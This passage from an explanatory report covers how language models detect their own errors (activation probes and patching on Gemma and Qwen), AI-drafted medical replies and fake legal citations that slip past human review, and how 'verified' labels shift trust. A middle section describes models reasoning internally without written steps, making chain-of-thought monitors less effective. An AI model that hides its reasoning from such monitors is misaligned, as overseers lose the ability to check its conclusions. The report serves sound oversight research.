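Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, with the temperature at zero, and it answers "Sydney". Asked whether that is correct, it answers "no". This example is invented, but models do reject some of their own answers this way. That is odd, because the model gave "Sydney" a higher probability than the right answer, "Canberra", and has received no new facts since. What information could it be using to detect the error?

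Research on human decisions offers two accounts of confidence. In a *first-order* account, a single signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence in it. For a language model, this signal would be the probability it assigned to the answer's words. The selected answer then always has the highest confidence, so this signal gives no basis for preferring another. In a *second-order* account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and can judge it wrong.

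Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a friend's suggestion is wrong. Similarly, a model has to produce "Sydney" from the question alone, but afterwards it can process the question and answer together.

A first-order model could still flag some of its own errors. If it gave "Sydney" a probability of 30% and every other city less, it could flag "Sydney" as probably wrong, though it could not rank Canberra higher. But then the probability the model gave its answer should predict which errors it flags, which researchers can test.

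### The experiment with trivia questions

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The test had three steps:

1. The model gave a short answer without reasons and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. A new prompt showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. It could reply only Y or N.
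3. The model saw the question, its answer and its verdict, and answered again.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Since 24.5% of its answers were wrong, the first section's formula implies that about 18% of the answers it endorsed were wrong. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second.

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed. Only about a third of these changes produced the right answer, and that share was similar for flagged and endorsed answers.

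In a smaller test, Gemma judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated field, compared with 59% of its own errors. This looks like the leniency towards one's own errors that Jin and colleagues found, but the comparison is not a fair test of it, because Gemma's errors all come from questions it had failed to answer, while GPT-4o's wrong answers covered every question, including the many that Gemma had answered correctly.

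The researchers compared how well different signals predict the verdict using *AUROC*, the chance that a signal correctly ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer that the model flagged against one that it endorsed. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among wrong answers, the probability of the answer's words scored 0.48 in one of the paper's analyses and 0.53 in another, which is no better than guessing. Stated confidence scored 0.74 and 0.70. The model's confidence therefore contained information about its coming verdict that the probability did not, which a purely first-order account does not explain.

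### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, its *activations*, for each token at each layer. Gemma has 62 layers, with 5,376 numbers per token in each. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the outcome, here whether the model went on to say Y or N, and then test the probe on other examples.

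Kumaran and colleagues took their main measurement of the model's activations at layer 30, at the line break directly after the answer. A model like Gemma processes text from left to right, so these activations can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later instruction to check. Kumaran (2026) had found that models store a confidence signal at this point and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

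The table compares the probe with the best prediction from outward behaviour, such as stated confidence and the probability of the answer. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller open model, on 3,500 questions.

| AUROC for predicting | Gemma, behaviour | Gemma, probe | Qwen, behaviour | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
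| Verdict on wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 | – | – |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.679 |

The second row matters most for catching errors. In the first row, the behavioural prediction also used the answer key, which nobody has in practice. For Gemma's wrong answers, one of the paper's figures shows 0.892 for the probe instead of 0.958, in what appears to be the same comparison. The difference is unexplained, but both values are far above 0.715.

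The probe detected more than the wording. Word frequencies and text length predicted the verdict on all answers with a score of only 0.564, and a probe on an early word of the question did not improve the behavioural prediction.

### Predicting the verdict is not the same as detecting the error

The AUROC of 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's judgment of its own answer, not how well it detects errors. In the second row, every answer is wrong, whether the model flags it or not. When the model confidently judges a wrong answer to be correct, the probe would largely make the same mistake.

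Across all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model leaned towards Y or N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. This supports the interpretation that the probe mostly detects an early version of the verdict.

Among the wrong answers that Gemma endorsed, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would later change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for behaviour. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about upcoming revisions that its "yes" verdicts did not show.

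The probe was much weaker at predicting which errors the model could correct. Its AUROC was 0.614, meaning that it ranks a successful revision above a failed one about 61% of the time. The paper also reports higher values for correction, 0.751 for Gemma and 0.774 for Qwen, but much of that prediction is easy because it includes wrong answers that the model left unchanged, which stay wrong.

Results were better on a task where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the part of this task where verdicts varied enough to study, the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.862. A model that rejects one of the three labels has only two left to choose from, whereas a trivia question has many possible answers.

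### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the signal affects the verdict. They changed the activations in 1,000 trials and measured how well Gemma still told right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, *d′*, is 0 when the verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, and rises as Gemma gets better at telling the two apart.

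They first replaced the internal representation of the answer's words with an average from other trials, so that the model no longer had the specific answer it was judging. Its *d′* fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations only at the line break, in a single layer. This raised *d′* to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. In Qwen, the same restoration recovered about 70%.

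Probes could also read the coming verdict at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect. A signal at either position would have looked just as convincing in the table above without influencing what the model did.

The researchers also tried the reverse, leaving the answer intact and erasing the signal at the line break, which did not change the verdicts. Erasing the activations at the last word of the answer severely impaired error detection, and in some middle layers erasing both impaired it further. The signal at the line break is therefore enough to restore most error detection but not necessary for it, apparently because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information.

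### What the text leaves out

A checker who reads only the answer "Sydney" and a fluent argument for it cannot see these activations. Stated confidence conveys part of the signal (the two have a correlation of 0.60), but among wrong answers it predicted the verdict much less well than the probe did. Steyvers and colleagues had found a similar loss of information, since the model's answer probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people reading its explanations could.

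Even a faithful justification is also limited, because it reports what led to the answer, and the evaluation at the line break happens after the answer. It could accurately describe how the model arrived at "Sydney" and still leave out that the evaluation then rated that answer as doubtful.

Gemma was told to give no reasons in this experiment, so applying the result to justifications is an inference. A model that writes at length might express more of its doubt. Podolak and Verma found in *Read Your Own Mind* that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it gave an answer and then a confidence rating. When they forced it to write out long reasoning before its final answer, its ratings became much more informative, even for simple questions of fact. Asking for more reasoning may therefore bring some of the hidden information into the text, but the earlier experiments on reasoning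 traces showed that the extra text can also sway a weak checker.

### Deciding when to call for a check

A developer with access to the activations could score every answer with a probe, using almost no extra computation, and turn to a search, a stronger checker or an expert only when the score is low. Kumaran and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the model revises its answer only when its activations indicate that it can do better.

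Gemma's results show how much such a system might miss. At the same error rate, 245 out of 1,000 answers would be wrong. If the probe exactly reproduced the model's own verdicts, it would send the expert about 78 wrong answers and 15 right ones, so more than four in five of the reviewed answers would need correcting. But the other 167 wrong answers, which the model had accepted, would go out without review.

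The developer could set a stricter threshold and send more answers to the expert. This is worthwhile only if it catches enough extra errors for each extra right answer the expert has to review, and the study does not report that ratio. A probe trained to predict whether answers are right might work better for this than one trained to predict the model's verdicts.

Ideally, the system would also separate errors that the model can repair from those that need an expert, but the trivia probe, at 0.614, is too weak for that. With one exception, the probes also carried over poorly between tasks. A probe fitted to verdicts on sentence pairs worked well on trivia (0.934), but one fitted on trivia reached only 0.587 on sentence pairs, and neither task's probe for successful corrections was much better than guessing on the other task. A hospital therefore could not assume that a probe fitted on trivia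 works on medical advice.

The evidence comes from two modest open models whose answers were usually one to three tokens long. In the bolt example from the first section, the answer follows an argument with a mistake halfway through, and we cannot infer from the trivia results whether the activations after "96%" would contain any sign of that mistake. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that reasoning models use a similar signal during their traces to decide when to go back and try something else, but they did not test this. Outside reviewers usually cannot use such a signal in a closed model, because they cannot read its activations.

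### Newer models write down less of their reasoning

Most checkers therefore have only the text to work with, and newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

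One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

Better training on ordinary text seems to be part of the cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without visible steps. Some changes to the models' architecture also improve this kind of reasoning. Since developers want better text prediction anyway, the trend will probably continue.

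If a model guesses internally and then writes a tidy justification, the checker sees only the justification. The checker can still test whether the argument is sound, but has less evidence of how the model reached its conclusion. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the strongest checkers could read a small model's trace, and this evidence probably helped them.

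## Expert review before an answer reaches its reader

An expert reviewer can check a model's text against knowledge that did not come from a model. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI-drafted reply suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. A physician replaced this suggestion with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

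The draft may have contained no false statements, but it left out a question. Nothing in the text pointed to the omission, so the physician had to think about the patient instead of the draft to find it.

A reviewer can spot a misspelt drug name from the text alone. Outdated vaccination advice reads just like current advice, so the reviewer has to know the current guidance or look it up. To find an omission, the reviewer has to work out what a good reply would contain, which is a large part of writing one. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, give much the same reason why omissions in medical notes are hard to spot.

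Omissions are also common. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate 356 notes by an *AI scribe*, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the record. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented information in 11.5%, and real information wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. They could report only errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

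Models often leave out questions when they draft replies to patients. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Models without special instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and about medication in 5%. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. A prompt that listed the usual topics of a reply raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 26%, but the models still offered assessments just as often.

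Most of the evidence on expert review comes from messages and notes like these. They contain more advice and factual statements than long arguments, so the evidence is more about whether experts catch confident errors than whether they detect wrong justifications.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro, Handley and colleagues tested such a review in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, in a simulation without real patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four drafts contained significant errors:

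- a misspelt drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and between seven and nine sent the draft without any edits. Only one physician corrected all four. If the physicians added no errors of their own, their review lowered the share of faulty messages from 22% to about 15%.

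For each faulty draft, at least four physicians edited the text but left the error in, so an edited draft has not necessarily been checked.

Nevertheless, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. They could not know how many errors they had missed, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of whether the process is safe.

Surprisingly, at least 13 physicians also missed the misspelt drug name, even though the error was visible in the text. The study included only one example of each kind of error, which is too few to rank them by how hard they are to spot.

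Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better models could make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Physicians in a real clinic might be more careful, since they often know the patient and are responsible for the outcome, but they might also be more rushed. Long experience protects reviewers only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

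The study measures how well physicians reviewed AI drafts. All of them worked from drafts, so it does not show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply, or whether the drafts made their replies worse.

### When review removed most errors

O'Kane and colleagues also cite a much better result from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). In that study, review by two different groups of people reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%.

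The study followed 217 notes that physicians at two American health systems had dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. To count the errors at each stage, the researchers made their own careful transcripts from the recordings. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

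| | After the software | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

The transcriptionists' edits reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians' review then removed about half of those that were left.

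The physicians received only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, so the difference doesn't mean that they were worse reviewers. They also had fewer errors to find, about two per note instead of 38, and rare errors are easier to overlook. They did better with the errors that mattered clinically. At their stage, total errors fell by 29%, while clinically significant errors fell by 49%.

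The transcriptionists had two advantages over Biro's physicians. Editing was their job, while the physicians had to fit it in between patients. The transcriptionists also had a recording, so they could find omissions by comparing the text with it. A draft reply to a patient has no such original, because nobody has yet decided what the right reply is.

AI scribes start from a recording, but the physician reviewing the note may not be able to replay it. O'Kane and colleagues note that some products keep the audio and others delete it, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects privacy, but the physician then has to check the note from memory.

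Even two reviews let some plain errors through. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the physician signed a note ordering the drug every four hours.

Transcriptionists also leave a row of question marks where they cannot understand the recording, so that the physician can fill in the missing word. Zhou and colleagues found that 16 of the 217 signed notes still had these marks, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant. The marks are easy to see, so the physicians who signed these notes had either not read them closely or not read them at all.

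### How clinicians use drafts in daily work

In ordinary use, clinicians can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected 23 studies of drafted replies. In trials with real patient messages, clinicians used roughly 12 to 36% of the drafts, and in one trial they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts.

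These figures look safer than Biro's, where the physicians' task was to edit the drafts, because a clinician who discards a draft also discards its errors. But a low rate of use does not show whether the drafts clinicians kept were correct, since people also reject drafts for being too long or having the wrong tone. That matters because, in a simulation that Hu and colleagues cite, about 7% of drafted replies to cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited.

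Clinicians keep far more of what AI scribes write. In vendor data on 960 notes from the pilot that Taylor and colleagues studied, physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing.

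A physician may leave a note unedited because it is already good. In the same pilot, physicians found no fault with 68% of the notes they rated, so they probably edited most faultless notes anyway. The wide range between physicians is harder to explain by draft quality alone. Differences in specialty and writing style will account for some of it, but some physicians may also have read less carefully.

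In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes. About 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Nearly half said they found errors in 10 to 30% of notes. These are the doctors' own estimates, and a doctor who reads quickly will find fewer errors and so see less reason to slow down.

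When clinicians do edit, they mostly change the substance. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. One clinician, for example, changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" twice a day to "500 mg". Only about 7% of the edited passages involved tone or how certain the note sounded.

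Review does correct real errors. But the sample contained only edited notes, and the researchers compared two versions of each without a recording of the consultation, so they could not tell what the clinicians had missed.

### The cost of careful editing

Careful review takes time, and saving time is the main reason for using drafts. Dartmouth's announcement of the study by Seegmiller and colleagues warned that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, but the researchers did not time anyone. The announcement described an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The researchers used nearly all of these to train models and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

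Instead, they estimated the editing by comparing each draft with a reply that a clinician had written. A trained model matched the two texts sentence by sentence and produced two figures. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already covers. The score combines them:

**2PR / (P + R)**

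If two sentences in a ten-sentence draft match something in the clinician's five-sentence reply, *P* is 0.2, *R* is 0.4 and the score is 0.27. The best models in the study scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25 to 26% reduction in editing.

In the example, the clinician has to read ten sentences, delete eight and write three, instead of writing five. The score cannot show whether this saves time, which depends on how fast the clinician reads and types.

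A low score doesn't mean the draft is wrong, either. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best models. Clinicians differ a lot in what they write to the same patient. This also makes review harder, because a reviewer can't treat every difference from their own reply as an error.

Studies that did measure time found small effects. In one trial in Hu's review, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. In another, times did not change, although clinicians reported less workload and exhaustion. In the New York study, staff answered messages 6.76% faster, but the system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never received one, which gave staff more to look through.

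Tim Burdick, a physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of it.

Reviewing a draft is meant to save time and catch omissions, but these goals conflict. A draft saves time only if reviewing it is faster than writing a reply, yet a reviewer has to do much of the same thinking as a writer to notice what is missing. Under pressure, reviewers can most easily skip that thinking, because the finished text looks the same without it.

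### Invented citations that lawyers signed

Lawyers face an easier version of the task. A model sometimes supports a legal argument with court decisions that do not exist, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. Readers can rarely tell from the text alone, but anyone with access to a legal database can look the case up in minutes, without making any judgement about the client.

Invented citations still reach the courts. Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse* reports that on 2 February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas sanctioned several lawyers for Lexos in a patent case, *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, and imposed fines totalling $12,000. The filings contained fabricated and misrepresented citations from AI tools.

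Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that two lawyers had not read the documents before filing. A third, the local lawyer in Kansas, had read them but had not checked the citations, despite having found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case. The judge, Julie Robinson, wrote that there was "simply no oversight provided by the many seasoned attorneys of record".

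The third lawyer's failure is more instructive because this lawyer did review the brief. Reading a brief can expose a weak argument, but it could not have revealed the fake citation, which looked like a real one.

Lawyers may also check citations less carefully when they come from a trusted tool. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026) reports that, in a Pennsylvania case, eight fake citations came from a tool described in the ruling as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

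Courts have responded mainly by holding lawyers to duties they already had. The ABA Journal explains that Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases requires lawyers to ensure that their filings are supported by evidence and by either existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in a 2026 opinion that it had considered a special rule on generative AI but decided the existing rules were enough.

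Some judges also look beyond the lawyer who wrote the document to the firm. In New York, a court called a law firm and its supervising lawyer to a hearing in December 2025 about a filing by one of the firm's lawyers (Kevins, 2026). The decision set out the duties of firms and supervisors but found no need for a disciplinary investigation, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at the firm. A procedure that requires someone to open every cited case would address the error directly, whereas a fine only gives lawyers a stronger reason to avoid it.

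Thomas Wilkinson, a lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal, is wary of shared responsibility and calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. The opposite risk is that several lawyers put their names to a document and each leaves the checking to the others.

Court decisions show that a qualified person can sign a filing without checking it at all, even under threat of punishment. They cannot show how often review fails, because judges never hear of the invented cases that lawyers find and remove.

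### Laws that rely on review

California's AB 3030 gives professional review a direct legal effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed this as existing law in August 2026.

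Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The exemption has a reasonable purpose, which is to give clinics an incentive to have a professional read every message. A physician who breaks the law answers to the state's medical board (Medical Board of California, 2024).

But the exemption covers any reviewed message, however poor the review. If Biro's physicians had been writing to real patients in California, those who read the ketoacidosis draft and sent it unchanged could have left out the disclaimer that an unreviewed message must carry. The child's parents would then have received wrong advice with no sign that a model had written it.

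The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more explicitly. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, names automation bias. The company that provides a high-risk AI system must supply it so that human overseers can remain aware that they may rely too much on its output.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

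Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, because a physician who knows about the bias still doesn't know which of 18 drafts contains the error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The provider of a drafting tool can display a warning, but the hospital decides how long a physician has to review each message.

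Article 14's rule for some biometric systems, described in the first section, is more concrete because it requires two *separate* checks. If two reviewers each missed two thirds of the errors, and their misses were unrelated, 44% of the errors would get past both. As with two models, the gain would be smaller if the reviewers tended to miss the same errors, and it could disappear if each relied on the other.

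### What a signature proves

A signature makes someone responsible for a text, so a patient or a court knows whom to hold to account and the signer has a reason to be careful. But it is weak evidence that the text is correct. Physicians signed notes that still contained a transcriptionist's question marks, and lawyers signed filings they had not read.

Edit rates and signing times are also imperfect measures of how carefully physicians review drafts. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, since a sudden change could reveal declining vigilance. But a physician can edit a draft and miss its error, or read a good draft closely and change nothing. Signing time includes the time a note spends waiting for the physician. In Zhou's study, the median time from the note's return to the physician's signature was more than 23 hours.

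A record of specific checks would be more informative. A lawyer could note that someone opened each cited case and confirmed that it supports the point, and a physician could note that the drug and dose match the patient's medication list. Such a list works for errors that a reviewer can find by checking an outside record. It works less well for omissions, because whoever writes the list has to anticipate what might be missing. Before opening the draft, a clinician could guard against omissions by writing down the likely causes and the questions to ask, but this would take up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

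A clinic could measure how many errors its reviewers miss by repeating Biro's test with its own staff, mixing drafts that contain known errors into a practice inbox that sends nothing to patients. Reviewers who knew about the test would probably read more carefully than usual, so the result would be closer to their best performance than to their everyday performance.

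## Showing readers the checker's verdict or the sources

Readers still see the errors that a checker or an expert misses. As the first section noted, showing readers that an answer was checked can increase their trust in those errors enough to cancel the benefit of checking.

### How much extra trust a check can afford

Suppose a system withholds every answer that the checker rejects. Let *a₀* be the share of wrong answers that readers act on when there is no check, and *a₁* the share they act on when the wrong answer has passed the check and carries a mark to say so. Out of *W* wrong answers, readers act on *W·a₀* without the check. With it, only *W*·FA wrong answers reach them, and they act on *W*·FA·*a₁*. The check reduces the number of errors acted on only if

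**a₁ < a₀ / FA**

If readers act on half of all wrong answers without a check, and the checker accepts 70% of wrong answers, the check helps only if readers act on less than 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%, of the wrong answers it accepts. With 200 wrong answers, readers act on 100 without the check. The checker accepts 140. If readers act on 60% of those, they act on 84 wrong answers, and at 80% they act on 112, which is worse than having no check.

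If a better checker accepts only 20% of wrong answers, 40 get through, and readers act on fewer wrong answers than before even if they believe all 40. In general, no amount of extra trust can cancel the benefit when FA is below *a₀*.

Part of the rise from *a₀* to *a₁* may come from the selection problem rather than the mark. In the first section's example, selection alone raised the share from 60% to 66%.

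Some systems show rejected answers with a warning instead of withholding them. Readers then act on some of those too. If that share is *a₂*, the condition becomes

**FA·a₁ + (1 − FA)·a₂ < a₀**

If readers in the example ignore the warning on one in five of the 60 rejected errors, they act on 12 of them. The limit for the approved errors then falls from 71% to 63%.

Both conditions count only wrong answers, so they leave out the benefit of a mark that gives readers more confidence in right answers and the harm of a check that rejects right answers.

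### Labels such as "verified"

The most direct way to measure *a₀* and *a₁* would be to show people the same wrong answers with and without a label such as "verified" or "reviewed by an expert". Few experiments have done this with language model answers. Most label experiments vary the stated author instead. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes one such experiment, in which 100 people rated medical answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI.

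The closest evidence on faulty reasoning comes from *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), in which 505 people rated comments on news stories from 1 to 5 for how logical they were. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. Each person was randomly assigned one label, which appeared on every comment they saw.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
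| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, so the labels mattered only when the reasoning was bad. People who saw either of the last two labels finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically.

It is unclear whether readers would rate an "expert-reviewed" answer more like one labeled "AI with human assistance" or one labeled "human." Participants took "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had refined an AI's ideas, which is fairly close to expert review, and this label raised ratings very little. But if readers treat a physician's approval as though the physician had written the answer, the effect could be closer to that of the "human" label.

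A medical-sounding label may do little to raise trust in AI advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) compared advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, people trusted the "AI nurse" no more than ChatGPT.

### When the verdict is wrong

The evidence on explicit verdicts is better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots told people whether news headlines were true, and researchers measured how much people's trust in each headline changed. A correct verdict on a true headline raised trust by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much, 0.96 and 1.02 points.

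The false headlines that the chatbot approved correspond to false acceptances, and trust in them rose by 0.45 and 0.27 points. People therefore resisted these verdicts to some extent, but on average the approval still made them more inclined to believe the headlines.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of a checker's output help readers. They had a model check sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Nine groups of online workers then judged the sentences themselves while seeing different parts of this output, and a tenth group worked without help.

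The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, and it was right on only about 60% of them. When it was right, workers who saw its search results and quotations judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, workers who saw this material judged 64.0% correctly, no worse than the 61.5% for workers without help.

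When workers saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% if the checker was right, but they did significantly worse than people without help if it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out. Showing the verdict with only a confidence figure also misled people, while showing the verdict alone did no statistically clear harm.

"Wrong" here includes both sentences the checker wrongly rejected and sentences it wrongly approved, so the results do not give a value for *a₁*. The results also come from the checker's hardest cases. A system that showed only the checker's confident verdicts would mislead people less often, though each wrong verdict might mislead them more.

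In a later round, when workers from the same pool had more practice, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence, lowered it.

### The traffic-light trial

A verdict can also serve as a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Seventy-two physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and the researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the recommendations.

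The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, the same for every case;
- a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light, which averaged the confidence of three models from different companies.

The trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the three models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

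Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large.

The trial cannot show which cue made the difference, because everyone in the treatment group saw both. The accuracy figure could have made physicians more careful in every case, while the light could have shown them where to look. Separating the two effects would take four groups: one with neither cue, one with each cue alone, and one with both.

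The published abstract also gives only one average for all six cases, with no separate results for right and wrong advice. An average gain of 7.6 points could mean a gain of 15.2 on the three flawed cases and no change on the others. It could equally mean a gain of 20 on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 on the others, if the cues made physicians doubt good advice. The registry entry lists a planned analysis by the colour of the light, which would help tell these possibilities apart.

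Because green was so hard to reach, the trial is better evidence about warnings than about marks of approval. Its conditions also favoured warnings. Half of the advice was wrong, far more than a physician would expect from a useful tool, and a model may find planted errors more easily than natural ones.

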